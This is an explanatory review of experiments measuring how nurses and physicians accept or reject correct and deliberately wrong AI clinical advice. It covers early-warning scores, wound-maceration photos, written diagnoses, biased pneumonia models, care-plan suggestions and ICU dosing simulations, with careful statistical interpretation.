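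Emergencies are rare on general wards. In the study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, there were 169 resuscitations, intensive-care transfers and rapid response calls in the 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) that nurses recorded, or about one for every 184. Intensive-care patients are sicker, but students who know they are being tested on detecting emergencies probably also expect more of them than a ward nurse does. This could raise their concern for every patient or make a low prediction more welcome.

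Real tools also produce many false alarms. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) tested an early warning score that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared for use on wards. In records from 21 hospitals, only 14.2% of the scores above its high-risk threshold preceded a death on the ward or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The tool also missed many chances to warn staff, since only 38.6% of the scores calculated in the 24 hours before one of these events were above the threshold.

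Combining these figures with the Ohio State percentages would not give the harm on a ward. A patient who recovers may well have been at high risk, so a high score for that patient is not necessarily a bad prediction. The losses of 96% to 120% apply to the most misleading predictions in the experiment. To estimate the damage in practice, a hospital would need to know how often its tool is that misleading about patients whom its nurses would otherwise have judged correctly. Neither Churpek and colleagues nor the Ohio State researchers set out to measure this.

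### Concern ratings and calls for help

Participants rated their concern as a number. They did not have to call a doctor, change how often they checked a patient or leave another patient waiting. A nurse whose concern falls from 9 to 7 may still call a doctor, while a smaller drop from 5 to 4 may be enough to stop another nurse from calling. The researchers' measure captures both changes, although only the second would affect the patient.

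Still, nurses' concern is closely tied to what they do. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) notes that early warning systems often include nurse worry as a reason to escalate care when other signs do not indicate deterioration. On the wards that Romero-Brufau and colleagues studied, nurses called a physician or another provider in 93% of cases when their worry rose to 2 out of 4 during a shift, and in 98% when it rose to 4. A prediction that lowers a nurse's concern enough probably prevents some calls.

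Hospitals include nurses' worry in their escalation rules because a nurse may notice something that the measurements miss. If an AI prediction calculated from those measurements influences how worried the nurse is, the hospital loses part of that independent check. Both reasons to call for help would then depend on the same algorithm. The Ohio State result makes this plausible, although nobody in the experiment was following an escalation rule.

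The worry scores do not translate directly into the experiment's scale, because a worry score of 2 had an agreed meaning, while a concern rating of 5 could mean different things to different students. Small differences may also matter little. When a bedside nurse and a charge nurse, who oversees the ward, scored the same patient, they gave the same number 70% of the time but agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating 93% of the time. An experiment that asked participants for both a rating and a decision about whether to call would show how many of the shifts in concern changed that decision.

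Calling may also be harder than the worry study suggests. A nurse quoted in *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills* described the self-doubt involved: "is the patient really sick enough to call?" A low percentage on the screen could wrongly persuade a doubtful nurse not to call. A student clicking on a scale does not face that doubt. Calling also does not guarantee that a provider will come to the bedside. Among patients whose worry score rose to 4, providers assessed only 43% at the bedside.

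A nurse on a ward also gets more chances to correct a mistake. The nurses in the worry study recorded 1,430 rises in worry to 2 or more during their shifts, about twice the 695 patient-shifts that began at that level. A nurse reassured by a wrong prediction at two o'clock may see the patient struggling at three. The experiment recorded one judgement per patient, so it cannot show how many mistakes nurses would correct in time, or whether a low prediction would make them slower to check the patient again.

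Too much concern for a stable patient may waste a doctor's visit, while too little concern for a patient in an emergency may be fatal. The published percentages combine these two kinds of error, so a tool that mostly caused unnecessary worry could score as badly as one that mostly caused missed emergencies.

### Many participants and ten patients

The Ohio State experiment used ten cases and had 462 participants, a large number for its field. The 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed had a median of 89 decision-makers, who made a median of 28 decisions each. The laboratory that ran the experiment usually works with 20 to 30 participants. Rayo told Ohio State University that the number of participants gave the team high confidence in its findings and recommendations.

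The number of students makes it unlikely that a few unusual ones produced the result, but it gives much less assurance that the result would hold for other patients. Frossard and Renaud (2019), in *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli*, explain the problem with an invented example. Many laboratories show people pictures of landscapes and houses and time how quickly they recognise the landscapes. Each picture file has an odd or even number of bytes, which cannot affect anyone's reactions, but in any particular set of pictures, the odd or the even landscapes will happen to be slightly easier to recognise. If the analysis ignores this, adding participants makes a false effect of file size more likely to appear significant, and with enough participants almost every laboratory will find one, half of them in each direction.

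The ten patients raise the same problem as the pictures. It does not undermine the comparison between ratings with and without a prediction, as long as both sets of ratings cover the same patients. There is good reason to believe that the predictions changed how concerned students were about these ten patients. The claim that performance falls as predictions get worse is less secure because it compares different patients. Those with the most misleading predictions may also have differed in how obvious their condition was or how quickly it changed, and ten cases are too few to separate these influences.

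Frossard and Renaud recommend treating the cases, like the participants, as a sample from a larger population. This gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty, but it can't make up for the small number of patients. If 60 nurses each judged 80 patients, they would produce 4,800 ratings, about as many as the 4,620 in the Ohio State experiment, and researchers would learn much more about which wrong predictions mislead people.

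## Experiments with wound images

The Ohio State experiment included too few licensed nurses to show how they respond to wrong advice. Researchers at Osnabrück University of Applied Sciences and their partners have since asked more than a hundred nurses, as well as physicians, to decide from a photograph whether the edge of a chronic wound was macerated.

### Judging a wound edge from a photograph

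Macerated skin has swollen and softened after long contact with fluid. *Prevalence of skin injuries related to medical adhesives in Brazilian hospitals* describes it as wrinkled and whitish or greyish, and friction damages it more easily. *Pressure Injuries* explains that maceration slows healing. If the red patch on the woman's heel opens into a weeping ulcer and the skin around it is macerated, she therefore needs a dressing that controls the fluid and protects that skin. A nurse who misses the maceration may choose a dressing that absorbs too little, while one who wrongly identifies it may choose a dressing that dries the wound out, which also slows healing.

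*Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025) measured how well clinicians detect maceration without AI. The researchers showed 481 nurses, physicians and other health professionals 30 photographs of leg ulcers, half of them macerated. No objective test for maceration is readily available, so they used only photographs on which five wound experts all agreed. Although these were clear cases, participants' average accuracy was 79.3%.

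Accuracy was 85.0% among people with a relevant formal qualification and 73.2% among the rest. The qualified group consisted of dermatologists, including those still in specialist training, and nurses with a certificate from ICW, a German wound-care association. The basic course for nurses involves 56 hours of teaching, 16 hours of shadowing or clinical practice, a written exam and a case report, according to ICW's *Information sheet wound seminars 2024* (2024). The certificate expires after five years unless renewed. After the researchers controlled for qualifications and self-confidence, years of work and a past focus on wound care made no significant difference to accuracy.

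Wounds on an ordinary ward are probably harder to judge than those in the German experiments. In *Variability in Nurses’ Assessments and Concordance of Multimodal Generative AI Models*, González-García, Villacorta Dos Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 18 nurses with wound training to assess 30 photographs that had not been chosen as clear-cut cases. On average, only 59.3% of the nurses chose the most common answer about the surrounding skin, and 43.7% chose the most common dressing. The nurses had more than two options, so these figures are not comparable with the German accuracy rates, but they show how uncertain a "correct" answer based on a photograph can be. A photograph also leaves out pain, smell and the history of the wound. Participants in the German experiments did not see the patient in person, unlike the nurses who piloted a wound app on hospital wards in *Effects of a transformer-based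 AI-based application to support incontinence-associated dermatitis*.

### Advice that was wrong half the time

*Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 133 nurses and 77 physicians received some wrong AI advice on this task. Each participant judged six photographs without AI, then six with an AI recommendation displayed beside the picture. Three of the six recommendations were wrong. The researchers told participants that they would see recommendations, but not that any could be incorrect. They also deliberately left out time pressure and competing work.

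The average false agreement rate was 0.394 for nurses and 0.375 for physicians. On average, nurses agreed with about 1.2 of the three wrong recommendations. The difference between nurses and physicians is small enough to be due to chance.

Participants could also answer "not sure", which the researchers counted as half an agreement, so 0.394 is not simply the share of wrong recommendations that nurses accepted. A nurse who was unsure about all three wrong recommendations would score 0.5, the same as a nurse who accepted one, rejected one and was unsure about the third. These two nurses might act differently on a ward, where someone who is unsure can ask a colleague or look again at the next dressing change. The researchers reached the same findings when they repeated the analysis counting only right and wrong answers, so the scoring does not explain their results.

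Certified wound training made a larger difference than profession. The 90 participants with it averaged 0.291, compared with 0.458 for the 120 without it. The researchers emailed 1,893 German hospitals and also recruited nurses from university programmes, and people interested in wounds were probably more willing to take part. About 43% of participants had the training, so a hospital where fewer nurses have it may average closer to 0.458.

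### Predicted rates for two nurses

People with wound training may also differ from others in their skill, profession or opinion of the tool. The researchers therefore used a regression, which estimates how much each characteristic matters when the others are held equal. The predicted false agreement rate starts at 0.600, and each characteristic raises or lowers it.

| Characteristic | Change in false agreement rate | 95% interval |
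|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy, all six right instead of none | −0.247 | −0.406 to −0.088 |
| Perceived benefit of the tool, per point | +0.025 | 0.007 to 0.043 |
| Certified wound training | −0.125 | −0.196 to −0.055 |
| Physician instead of nurse | −0.091 | −0.164 to −0.017 |
| Woman instead of man | −0.079 | −0.149 to −0.010 |
| Age, per year | less than 0.001 | −0.003 to 0.003 |

The perceived benefit score combines ratings of the tool's effectiveness, efficiency and usefulness. The size of the coefficients suggests that the score is an average on a scale from 1 to 7, and the following calculations rely on that assumption.

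Take two female nurses who both rate the tool's benefit at 4. The first has no wound certificate and got three of the first six photographs right:

0.600 − (0.247 × 0.5) + (0.025 × 4) − 0.079 = 0.50

The second has a certificate and got all six right:

0.600 − (0.247 × 1) + (0.025 × 4) − 0.125 − 0.079 = 0.25

The model predicts that nurses like the first will agree with half of the wrong recommendations and nurses like the second with a quarter. Training and unaided accuracy each account for half of the difference. If the second nurse rated the tool's benefit at 7 instead of 4, her predicted rate of agreement would rise to 32%.

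These are averages for groups of similar nurses, and individuals vary widely. The six characteristics together explain only 23.8% of the variation in false agreement. Each nurse received three wrong recommendations, so no single nurse could score exactly 0.25.

Participants rated the tool's benefit after using it, so the regression does not show whether a good opinion of the tool led them to accept wrong advice or accepting the advice led them to rate the tool more highly.

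### How much of the agreement the advice caused

Some participants would have made the same mistakes without the tool. The researchers measured each participant's unaided accuracy but did not report the average, so readers cannot directly compare it with the false agreement rates.

The regression gives a rough estimate of participants' average unaided accuracy. For an equation of this kind, entering the average participant's characteristics should return the average false agreement rate, which was 0.387. The only unknowns are average unaided accuracy and average perceived benefit. An average benefit rating of 4 would mean that participants got about 73% of the first six photographs right, and a rating of 5 would mean about 83%. The 79.3% accuracy in the 2025 study falls between these estimates.

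Participants would therefore have been wrong about roughly 17% to 27% of the photographs without advice, compared with 39% when the advice was wrong. On these figures, wrong advice raised the error rate by about 12 to 22 percentage points. This assumes that the photographs with wrong advice were no harder than the first six. Because everyone judged the unaided photographs first, it also assumes that participants did not tire or improve.

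The same problem affects the result on training. In the 2025 study, unqualified participants made 11.8 percentage points more errors than qualified ones when no AI was involved. In the 2024 experiment, the gap in false agreement between untrained and trained participants was 16.7 points. The studies used different photographs and defined the trained group differently, so comparing these gaps gives only weak evidence. It suggests that trained people were misled less often largely because they were better at recognising maceration, not because they were more suspicious of the tool.

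Some of the apparent effect of training in the regression may be ordinary skill that the short test missed. Training still lowers false agreement by 0.125 among people with the same unaided accuracy, but six photographs measure accuracy poorly. A nurse who would be right 80% of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of getting all six right and a one in three chance of getting no more than four.

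This distinction affects what training a hospital might offer. If the benefit comes from recognising maceration, a course on wounds would help even if it did not cover AI. The experiment cannot establish that such a course would help, because participants had chosen their own training. People who sign up for 72 hours of wound education may already be more careful observers.

### What an odds ratio of 10 means

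In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 nurses and physicians, six each. As in the 2024 experiment, participants judged photographs on their own before seeing AI recommendations, some of which were wrong. The designs are so similar that this is probably a new analysis of the same experiment with a few more participants. If so, the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

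The new analysis assessed whether each decision was correct, across both correct and incorrect AI recommendations. The odds of a correct decision were ten times as high when the recommendation was correct as when it was wrong. All 1,338 decisions were made with AI advice, so the analysis does not show the effect of having the tool.

The paper describes participants as "ten times more likely" to be correct, but this figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If people are right 60% of the time with wrong advice, they make 1.5 correct decisions for every wrong one. Ten times those odds is 15 correct decisions for every wrong one, or 94%, which is only about 1.6 times as high as 60%.

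The same odds ratio corresponds to quite different changes in probability, depending on how often people are right when the advice is wrong:

| Correct with wrong advice | Correct with right advice, if the odds ratio is 10 | Ratio of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 87% | 2.2 |
| 60% | 94% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 98% | 1.2 |

The 2024 results suggest that the middle row is closest, since participants were right about 61% of the time when the advice was wrong, counting "not sure" as half right.

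*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) explains that odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities only when the outcome is uncommon, below about 10%. It cites a trial of two adrenaline labels, in which 11 of 14 doctors made a dosing error with one label and 3 of 14 with the other. The odds ratio was 13.4, but errors were only 3.7 times as common with the first label. Correct answers about maceration are even more common than these errors, so the odds ratio exaggerates the difference more.

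Even when read correctly, the rise from 60% to 94% is large, since it means that about one decision in three depended on whether the software was right. But part of that difference may come from the photographs. According to the 2026 paper, the recommendations were based on an image classifier. If the wrong ones were the classifier's mistakes, they may have concerned wounds that people also find difficult, and participants would have done worse on those wounds even without advice.

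The AI had no clear overall effect compared with the unaided phase, as one would expect when gains from good advice and losses from bad advice are about equal. If people are right 94% of the time with good advice and 60% with bad, and half of the advice is bad, they will be right 77% of the time overall. This is close to the 79.3% that clinicians achieved alone in the 2025 study.

A tool that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question is no better than a coin toss, and hospitals would be unlikely to buy one. In *Automatic Classification of Diabetic Foot Ulcer Images*, Hüsers, Hafer and colleagues found that an early version of the maceration classifier was right about 69% of the time, which they considered probably too low for automatic classification in real care. If people using a tool of that accuracy reacted to good and bad advice as the participants did, they would be right about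 83% of the time. The equivocal overall result is therefore weak evidence of whether a wound tool would help on a ward, where the damage done by each wrong recommendation is more relevant.

### Nurses and physicians

The two analyses appear to give conflicting results on profession. In the 2024 regression, physicians agreed with wrong advice significantly less often than nurses, but in the 2026 analysis, profession had no significant effect on accuracy.

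The gap in false agreement between nurses and physicians was only 0.019 before adjustment but 0.091 after it. This can happen if the nurses in the sample were more likely than the physicians to have wound training or to be women, since both characteristics were associated with less false agreement. For example, the change would be fully explained if each characteristic were 35 percentage points more common among nurses. The adjusted figure compares nurses and physicians with the same training, gender and unaided accuracy. The unadjusted figure, which shows almost no difference, is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how often its own nurses and physicians will be misled.

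The analyses also differed in that the first covered only decisions made with wrong advice, while the second covered all decisions. Suppose that nurses are right 94% of the time with good advice and 60% with bad, while physicians, who are more sceptical of all advice, are right 86% and 68% of the time. The physicians would agree with wrong advice less often, but if half the advice were wrong, both groups would be right 77% of the time overall. Profession would then matter in the first analysis but not in the second, and the two results would be consistent. The physicians in this example show less overreliance than the nurses but more underreliance, and whether that is an improvement depends on how often the tool is wrong.

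Scepticism could also explain why perceived benefit mattered in 2024 but trust in AI did not in 2026. People who trust a tool accept more of both its good and its bad advice, and with equal amounts of each, the effects may cancel out.

Another possible reason is how the researchers classified expertise. The 2024 analysis classified it by certified wound training, so a dermatologist without a certificate would have counted as an untrained physician and made physicians as a group look more resistant to wrong advice. The 2025 study counted dermatologists as formally qualified. If the 2026 analysis did too, it would have attributed to qualifications some of the advantage that the 2024 analysis attributed to being a physician. The 2026 analysis also included work experience, which was associated with higher accuracy and which the 2024 analysis had left out.

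*Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, a poster by Busch, Kücking and Hübner that summarises all three studies, lists being a physician among the characteristics of people who resist wrong AI output. The 2024 regression supports this for physicians and nurses who are otherwise alike. But in the experiment itself, nurses agreed with wrong advice almost exactly as often as physicians did, so the regression does not show that nurses are generally easier to mislead.

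Gender was more consistently associated with the results than profession was. Women agreed with wrong advice less often than men in the first analysis and made more correct decisions in the second (odds ratio 1.55). In the 2025 study, where nobody saw any advice, women and men were about equally accurate (79.0% and 80.6%), so women may have handled the advice differently rather than been better at recognising maceration. The researchers had not expected this difference and did not test an explanation. If the first two analyses share most of their participants, the finding also needs confirming in a new group.

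## Accepting or rejecting written diagnoses and treatments

In the wound experiments, participants judged a single visible feature. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested how 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians responded to written diagnoses and treatment recommendations. The participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

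### Twenty-one cases with feedback

Each participant read 21 vignettes about common adult complaints, each with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers had ChatGPT draft the cases from a 2010 medical textbook and write deliberately wrong recommendations for some, and a physician reviewed the results. They made two series of cases and randomly assigned 34 participants to each. Each series had 10 right and 11 wrong recommendations and began with four right ones.

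Participants first accepted or rejected the recommendation. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The researchers averaged these three ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how hard the case would be to diagnose without AI. They learned whether the recommendation was right only after giving all their ratings. They gained 10 points for accepting a right recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost 10 otherwise.

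| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 568 | 112 | 680 |
| Wrong recommendation | 374 | 374 | 748 |
| Total | 942 | 486 | 1,428 |

On average, participants accepted 5.5 of 11 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 1.6 of 10 right ones (16.5%).

Participants made the correct choice 942 times out of 1,428 (66%), by accepting 568 right recommendations and rejecting 374 wrong ones. They also accepted 374 wrong recommendations, so the total number they accepted happened to be 942 as well. Someone who accepted everything would have been correct 680 times (48%), and someone who rejected everything 748 times (52%). Participants therefore did better than they would have under either policy, although accepting everything could produce better results than their judgement if the tool were much more accurate.

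In this experiment, a nurse could choose correctly by rejecting a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one, so the 66% is not comparable with the accuracy of clinicians who have to name the illness themselves.

Feedback did not make participants noticeably better at catching errors. They accepted the first wrong recommendation in 28 of 68 cases (41%) and the ten later ones in 346 of 680 (51%). The later errors may have been harder to spot. Still, participants accepted 66% of all recommendations even though the feedback showed that more than half were wrong.

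### Lower trust and frequent acceptance

With other characteristics held equal, trust scores were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. Participants rated their trust before receiving feedback on the case, so they seem to have noticed a problem with at least some of the wrong recommendations. Part of the difference may come from the cases, because the researchers did not show the same case with a right recommendation to some participants and a wrong one to others.

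Participants trusted wrong advice less than right advice, but still moderately. For a nurse with average attitudes and up to ten years' experience who is halfway through the first series and finds the case fairly easy, the researchers' statistical model predicts a trust score of 4.8 if the advice is right and 4.0 if it is wrong. Since 4 is the midpoint of the scale, it is not very surprising that participants accepted about half of the wrong recommendations.

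These averages do not show that individuals acted against their judgement. Suppose half of the participants rate a wrong recommendation at 6 and accept it, while the other half rate it at 2 and reject it. The average trust score is 4 and the acceptance rate is 50%, even though everyone acted in line with their rating. The averages would be the same if everyone rated it at 4 and half accepted it. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants' trust in a recommendation predicted whether they accepted it, so we do not know how often people accepted advice they distrusted.

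The order of the questions may have made ratings and decisions look more consistent than they were. Participants decided before rating their trust, and someone who has just accepted a recommendation may rate it more highly to justify the choice. They also had no way to express doubt when deciding.

A hospital that finds its nurses trust wrong advice less than right advice still needs to check how often they follow the wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, similarly notes that self-reported confidence can stay the same while reliance changes.

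### Difficulty, enthusiasm and the previous case

Participants trusted advice 0.47 points less when they rated the case as at least moderately difficult. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between right and wrong advice was also 0.33 points smaller on difficult cases. Participants seem to have doubted the advice more on these cases but been less able to tell whether it was right.

The direction of causation is uncertain because participants had already seen the AI's recommendation when they rated how difficult the case was. If the AI suggests a diagnosis that does not fit the symptoms, a nurse may find the case confusing and rate it as harder.

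Before the experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted to use AI in their practice. Each extra point was associated with a trust score 0.39 points higher. Trust therefore differed about as much between participants two points apart on this scale as it did between right and wrong advice. Enthusiastic participants were not clearly better or worse at telling right advice from wrong. When the researchers analysed the two series separately, the association between enthusiasm and trust was clear in only one.

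Abi Khalil and colleagues list lack of trust among the barriers to introducing decision support for nursing care plans. A hospital might respond by promoting its tool to reluctant nurses. If the promotion raises trust, nurses could become more willing to accept the tool's mistakes as well as its good advice.

Trust in one recommendation also predicted trust in the next. When a rating was two points higher on one case, the next rating tended to be about half a point higher. Participants may have carried over their recent impression of the AI, so that a good suggestion made them more receptive to the next. But some people give high ratings to everything, which would also make consecutive ratings similar, so the researchers do not conclude that trust in one case caused trust in the next.

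Over the whole experiment, trust fell by about 1.1 points in the first series and barely changed in the second. The two series used different cases, and some of the errors came at different points. Only the second had a time limit, and 25 of its 34 participants had more than ten years' experience, compared with 13 in the first. The experiment therefore cannot show which of these differences affected trust.

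### Limits of the experiment

Fifty accept-or-reject decisions are missing, all from the series with a 45-second limit per case. The researchers counted them as rejections, assuming that anyone who trusted a recommendation enough to act on it would have accepted it in time. Without them, participants accepted 51.7% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13.2% of right ones. They made the correct choice in 918 of 1,378 decisions (67%), so the main result hardly changes, but the original count may overstate underreliance. Participants completed the trust and difficulty ratings in all 50 cases, which suggests that some were undecided or overlooked the accept-or-reject question.

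A larger uncertainty is whether the participants were nurses and physicians. The researchers recruited them through a company that pays people to answer surveys, and nobody independently checked their licenses. The analysis included 68 of the 113 participants. The company did not provide enough information to tell how many of the other 45 were ineligible and how many did not finish the survey. If some participants had no clinical training, the experiment may overstate how often nurses accept wrong advice.

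The acceptance counts also combine nurses and physicians. Nurses received 649 of the 748 wrong recommendations, so their false agreement rate must be between 42% and 58%, depending on how the nine physicians responded. Trust did not clearly differ between the professions, but nine physicians are too few to rule out a difference.

The task also fell outside the usual work of registered nurses, who do not normally make medical diagnoses or choose drugs. They may therefore have accepted more wrong advice in this experiment than they would about decisions they make every day. Choudhury and colleagues recommend that future studies use cases suited to participants' roles.

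The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, and participants never gave their own diagnosis, so we cannot tell how many of the 374 acceptances the advice caused.

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's might also have changed how they responded. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) compared dermatologists' decisions before and after they saw AI advice. The dermatologists kept their own answer 85.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but followed the AI only 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. They were specialists judging images in their own field, so their resistance to advice may have come from expertise, from having already committed to an answer, or from both.

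### Biased models and nurse practitioners

Two experiments led by Sarah Jabbour at the University of Michigan measured clinicians' accuracy without AI, and both included nurse practitioners. The first, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs cannot keep up with the body's needs. Participants judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

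Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that participants were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The researchers also trained deliberately biased models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or older. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

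About half of the participants also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the AI. When the model was biased by age, the map could highlight low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia. A clinician who understood the map could have seen that the prediction had a poor basis. But Healthcare Dive reports that the maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the standard model, participants who saw the maps gained 4.4 points.

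Jabbour suggested that clinicians have to understand an explanation before it can help them. A heat map shows where the model's evidence is, but the clinician still has to work out whether that evidence is relevant. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on heat maps than against explanations in general, and the same applies to the highlighted data in the Ohio State experiment.

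The second experiment extended to clinicians' treatment decisions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD, or none of these. Each participant treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The main analysis compared decisions with and without AI about the same patients and conditions, using 28 predictions on which the AI was almost always wrong.

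Clinicians made the correct treatment decision 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong predictions. The wrong predictions therefore raised their error rate by only 12 percentage points, from 38% to 50%. The 50% acceptance rate in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues may likewise include decisions that nurses would have gotten wrong without the advice, but the proportion could be quite different because the cases and participants were different.

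Accuracy fell from 66% to 48% among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and from 62% to 52% among physicians. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the first group, who have shorter medical training, may be less confident in their own judgement or more inclined to agree with outside opinions. Without AI, this group did at least as well as the physicians, so weaker diagnostic skill is not an obvious explanation. The researchers did not test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Only 14 participants were nurse practitioners, too few to analyse separately from the 52 physician assistants.

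Wrong predictions increased both unnecessary and missed treatment. Participants gave unneeded treatments in 55% of the relevant decisions, up from 40% without AI, and left out needed treatments in 41%, up from 31%. For the woman with pneumonia, a falsely low score could lead a nurse practitioner to leave out the antibiotic.

Some participants saw a version that withheld nearly all wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. This brought unnecessary treatment back to about the rate without AI, but participants still missed needed treatments in 42% of decisions. Before starting, they had confirmed that a missing prediction did not rule out the disease. Some may still have found it reassuring, or focused on the diseases the AI did score. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a real system would probably withhold fewer of its wrong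 predictions.

Even in this study, which recruited through hospitals, 13 people completed the survey unusually quickly at an odd hour. The researchers contacted them to verify their medical training, received no reply and excluded them. This is a reason to treat the unverified credentials in the nurses' experiment as a serious limitation.

### Care-plan suggestions and a blinking button

Updating a care plan is much closer to a registered nurse's daily work than making a medical diagnosis. *Use of Simulation to Study Nurses Acceptance and Non-Acceptance* (Sousa, Dunn Lopez and colleagues, 2015) reports how 21 nurses responded to care-plan suggestions from software. The nurses sat in a life-size simulated nursing station, with the sights and sounds of a busy ward, and updated plans for two fictitious patients near the end of life. The software offered eight suggestions, such as making pain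 a higher priority, based on past patients' records and published evidence.

Nurses opened the suggestions by clicking a blinking red button. The button disappeared if they adopted everything on the list, stopped blinking if they adopted some of it, and kept blinking if they adopted nothing. They accepted 123 of 168 suggestions (73%), and only two nurses accepted all eight.

The researchers worried that nurses were accepting suggestions just to stop the blinking, so they asked the nurses why they had accepted them. All 20 nurses who answered the question agreed that they had accepted suggestions because these were good for the patients. But 10 of 17 also agreed that they had wanted to make the button go away, and 7 of 21 agreed that they had accepted suggestions because they did not know what to do. Six of 20 had added other items to the plan, hoping to remove the button.

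Nurses could agree with several reasons for accepting suggestions, and they answered for all the suggestions together, so we cannot tell whether anyone accepted a particular suggestion only because of the button. Their reasons for rejecting suggestions are even less clear. Just over half rejected a suggestion to add respiratory monitoring, but few nurses agreed with any of the reasons the questionnaire offered for rejecting suggestions.

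The 21 nurses belonged to a larger trial that Keenan, Dunn Lopez and colleagues published in 2017 as *Toward Meaningful Care Plan Clinical Decision Support*. The trial randomly assigned 60 nurses to work with or without suggestions. On the first of three simulated shifts, nurses with suggestions adopted 80% of the recommended changes, while nurses without them made 38% of the same changes. By the third shift the figures were 73% and 49%. Some of the suggestions therefore sped up changes that nurses would eventually have made anyway.

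Other suggestions led nurses to make changes that few would have made alone. For example, the software advised removing treatments that no longer suited a dying patient, such as monitoring that often requires painful blood tests. On the first shift, roughly 60% to 70% of nurses who received suggestions removed these treatments, compared with at most 13% of nurses without suggestions. This advice was good, but a tool that can persuade most nurses to remove an unnecessary treatment might also persuade some to remove one that the patient needs.

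The trial included no inappropriate suggestions, so it could not test whether nurses would recognise them. Keenan and colleagues argue that the nurses showed critical thinking because they rejected some suggestions. But by the researchers' own standard these rejections were mistakes, and a nurse who rejects good suggestions will not necessarily recognise bad ones. Keenan heads the company that owns the care-planning software, a conflict of interest that the papers disclose.

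A later study, *Examining Care Planning Efficiency and Clinical Decision Support Adoption* (Yao, Dunn Lopez and colleagues, 2023), also found high acceptance of sound advice. In it, 203 hospital nurses worked through similar cases on their own computers. The researchers recruited them from state licensing lists, which removes much of the doubt about their credentials. On average, nurses adopted 89% of the suggestions, whether shown as text alone or with a table or graph. The trial had no group without suggestions, so it does not show how many of the suggested changes nurses would have made anyway.

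Yao and colleagues ask what would help nurses recognise flawed recommendations without spending too long checking sound ones. Researchers could begin to answer this by adding a few wrong suggestions to the same simulation, such as removing pain relief from a patient who still needs it. If they also included an unaided group, like the one in the 2017 trial, they could count how many harmful changes nurses made because of the advice.

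## What experiments with physicians and medical students add

Experiments with physicians and medical students address four questions that the experiments on nurses leave largely open. These are whether people catch obvious errors more often than subtle ones, whether a convincing explanation makes a wrong answer harder to reject, how well experience protects people from wrong advice, and what happens when a tool fails to raise an alert that it should. The decisions physicians and medical students make only partly resemble those of nurses.

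### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers at Imperial College London set up a room with a patient mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a screen for an AI system's advice. One researcher played the bedside nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis and decided how much intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give over the next hour. They then saw the AI's recommended doses and could change their own.

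The researchers made up the AI's advice, which was safe for four patients and unsafe for two. Every physician received safe advice on the first patient, to establish some trust in the tool. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. After showing the advice, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically.

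The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes requests for a senior colleague's opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the advice. That leaves about six of 76 unsafe recommendations that the physician neither stopped nor referred to anyone. The paper's abstract compares the 92% with the 29%, but the comparison is uneven because only the 92% includes requests for help. Physicians also asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations. They had wanted senior help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so the unsafe doses did not prompt all of the later requests.

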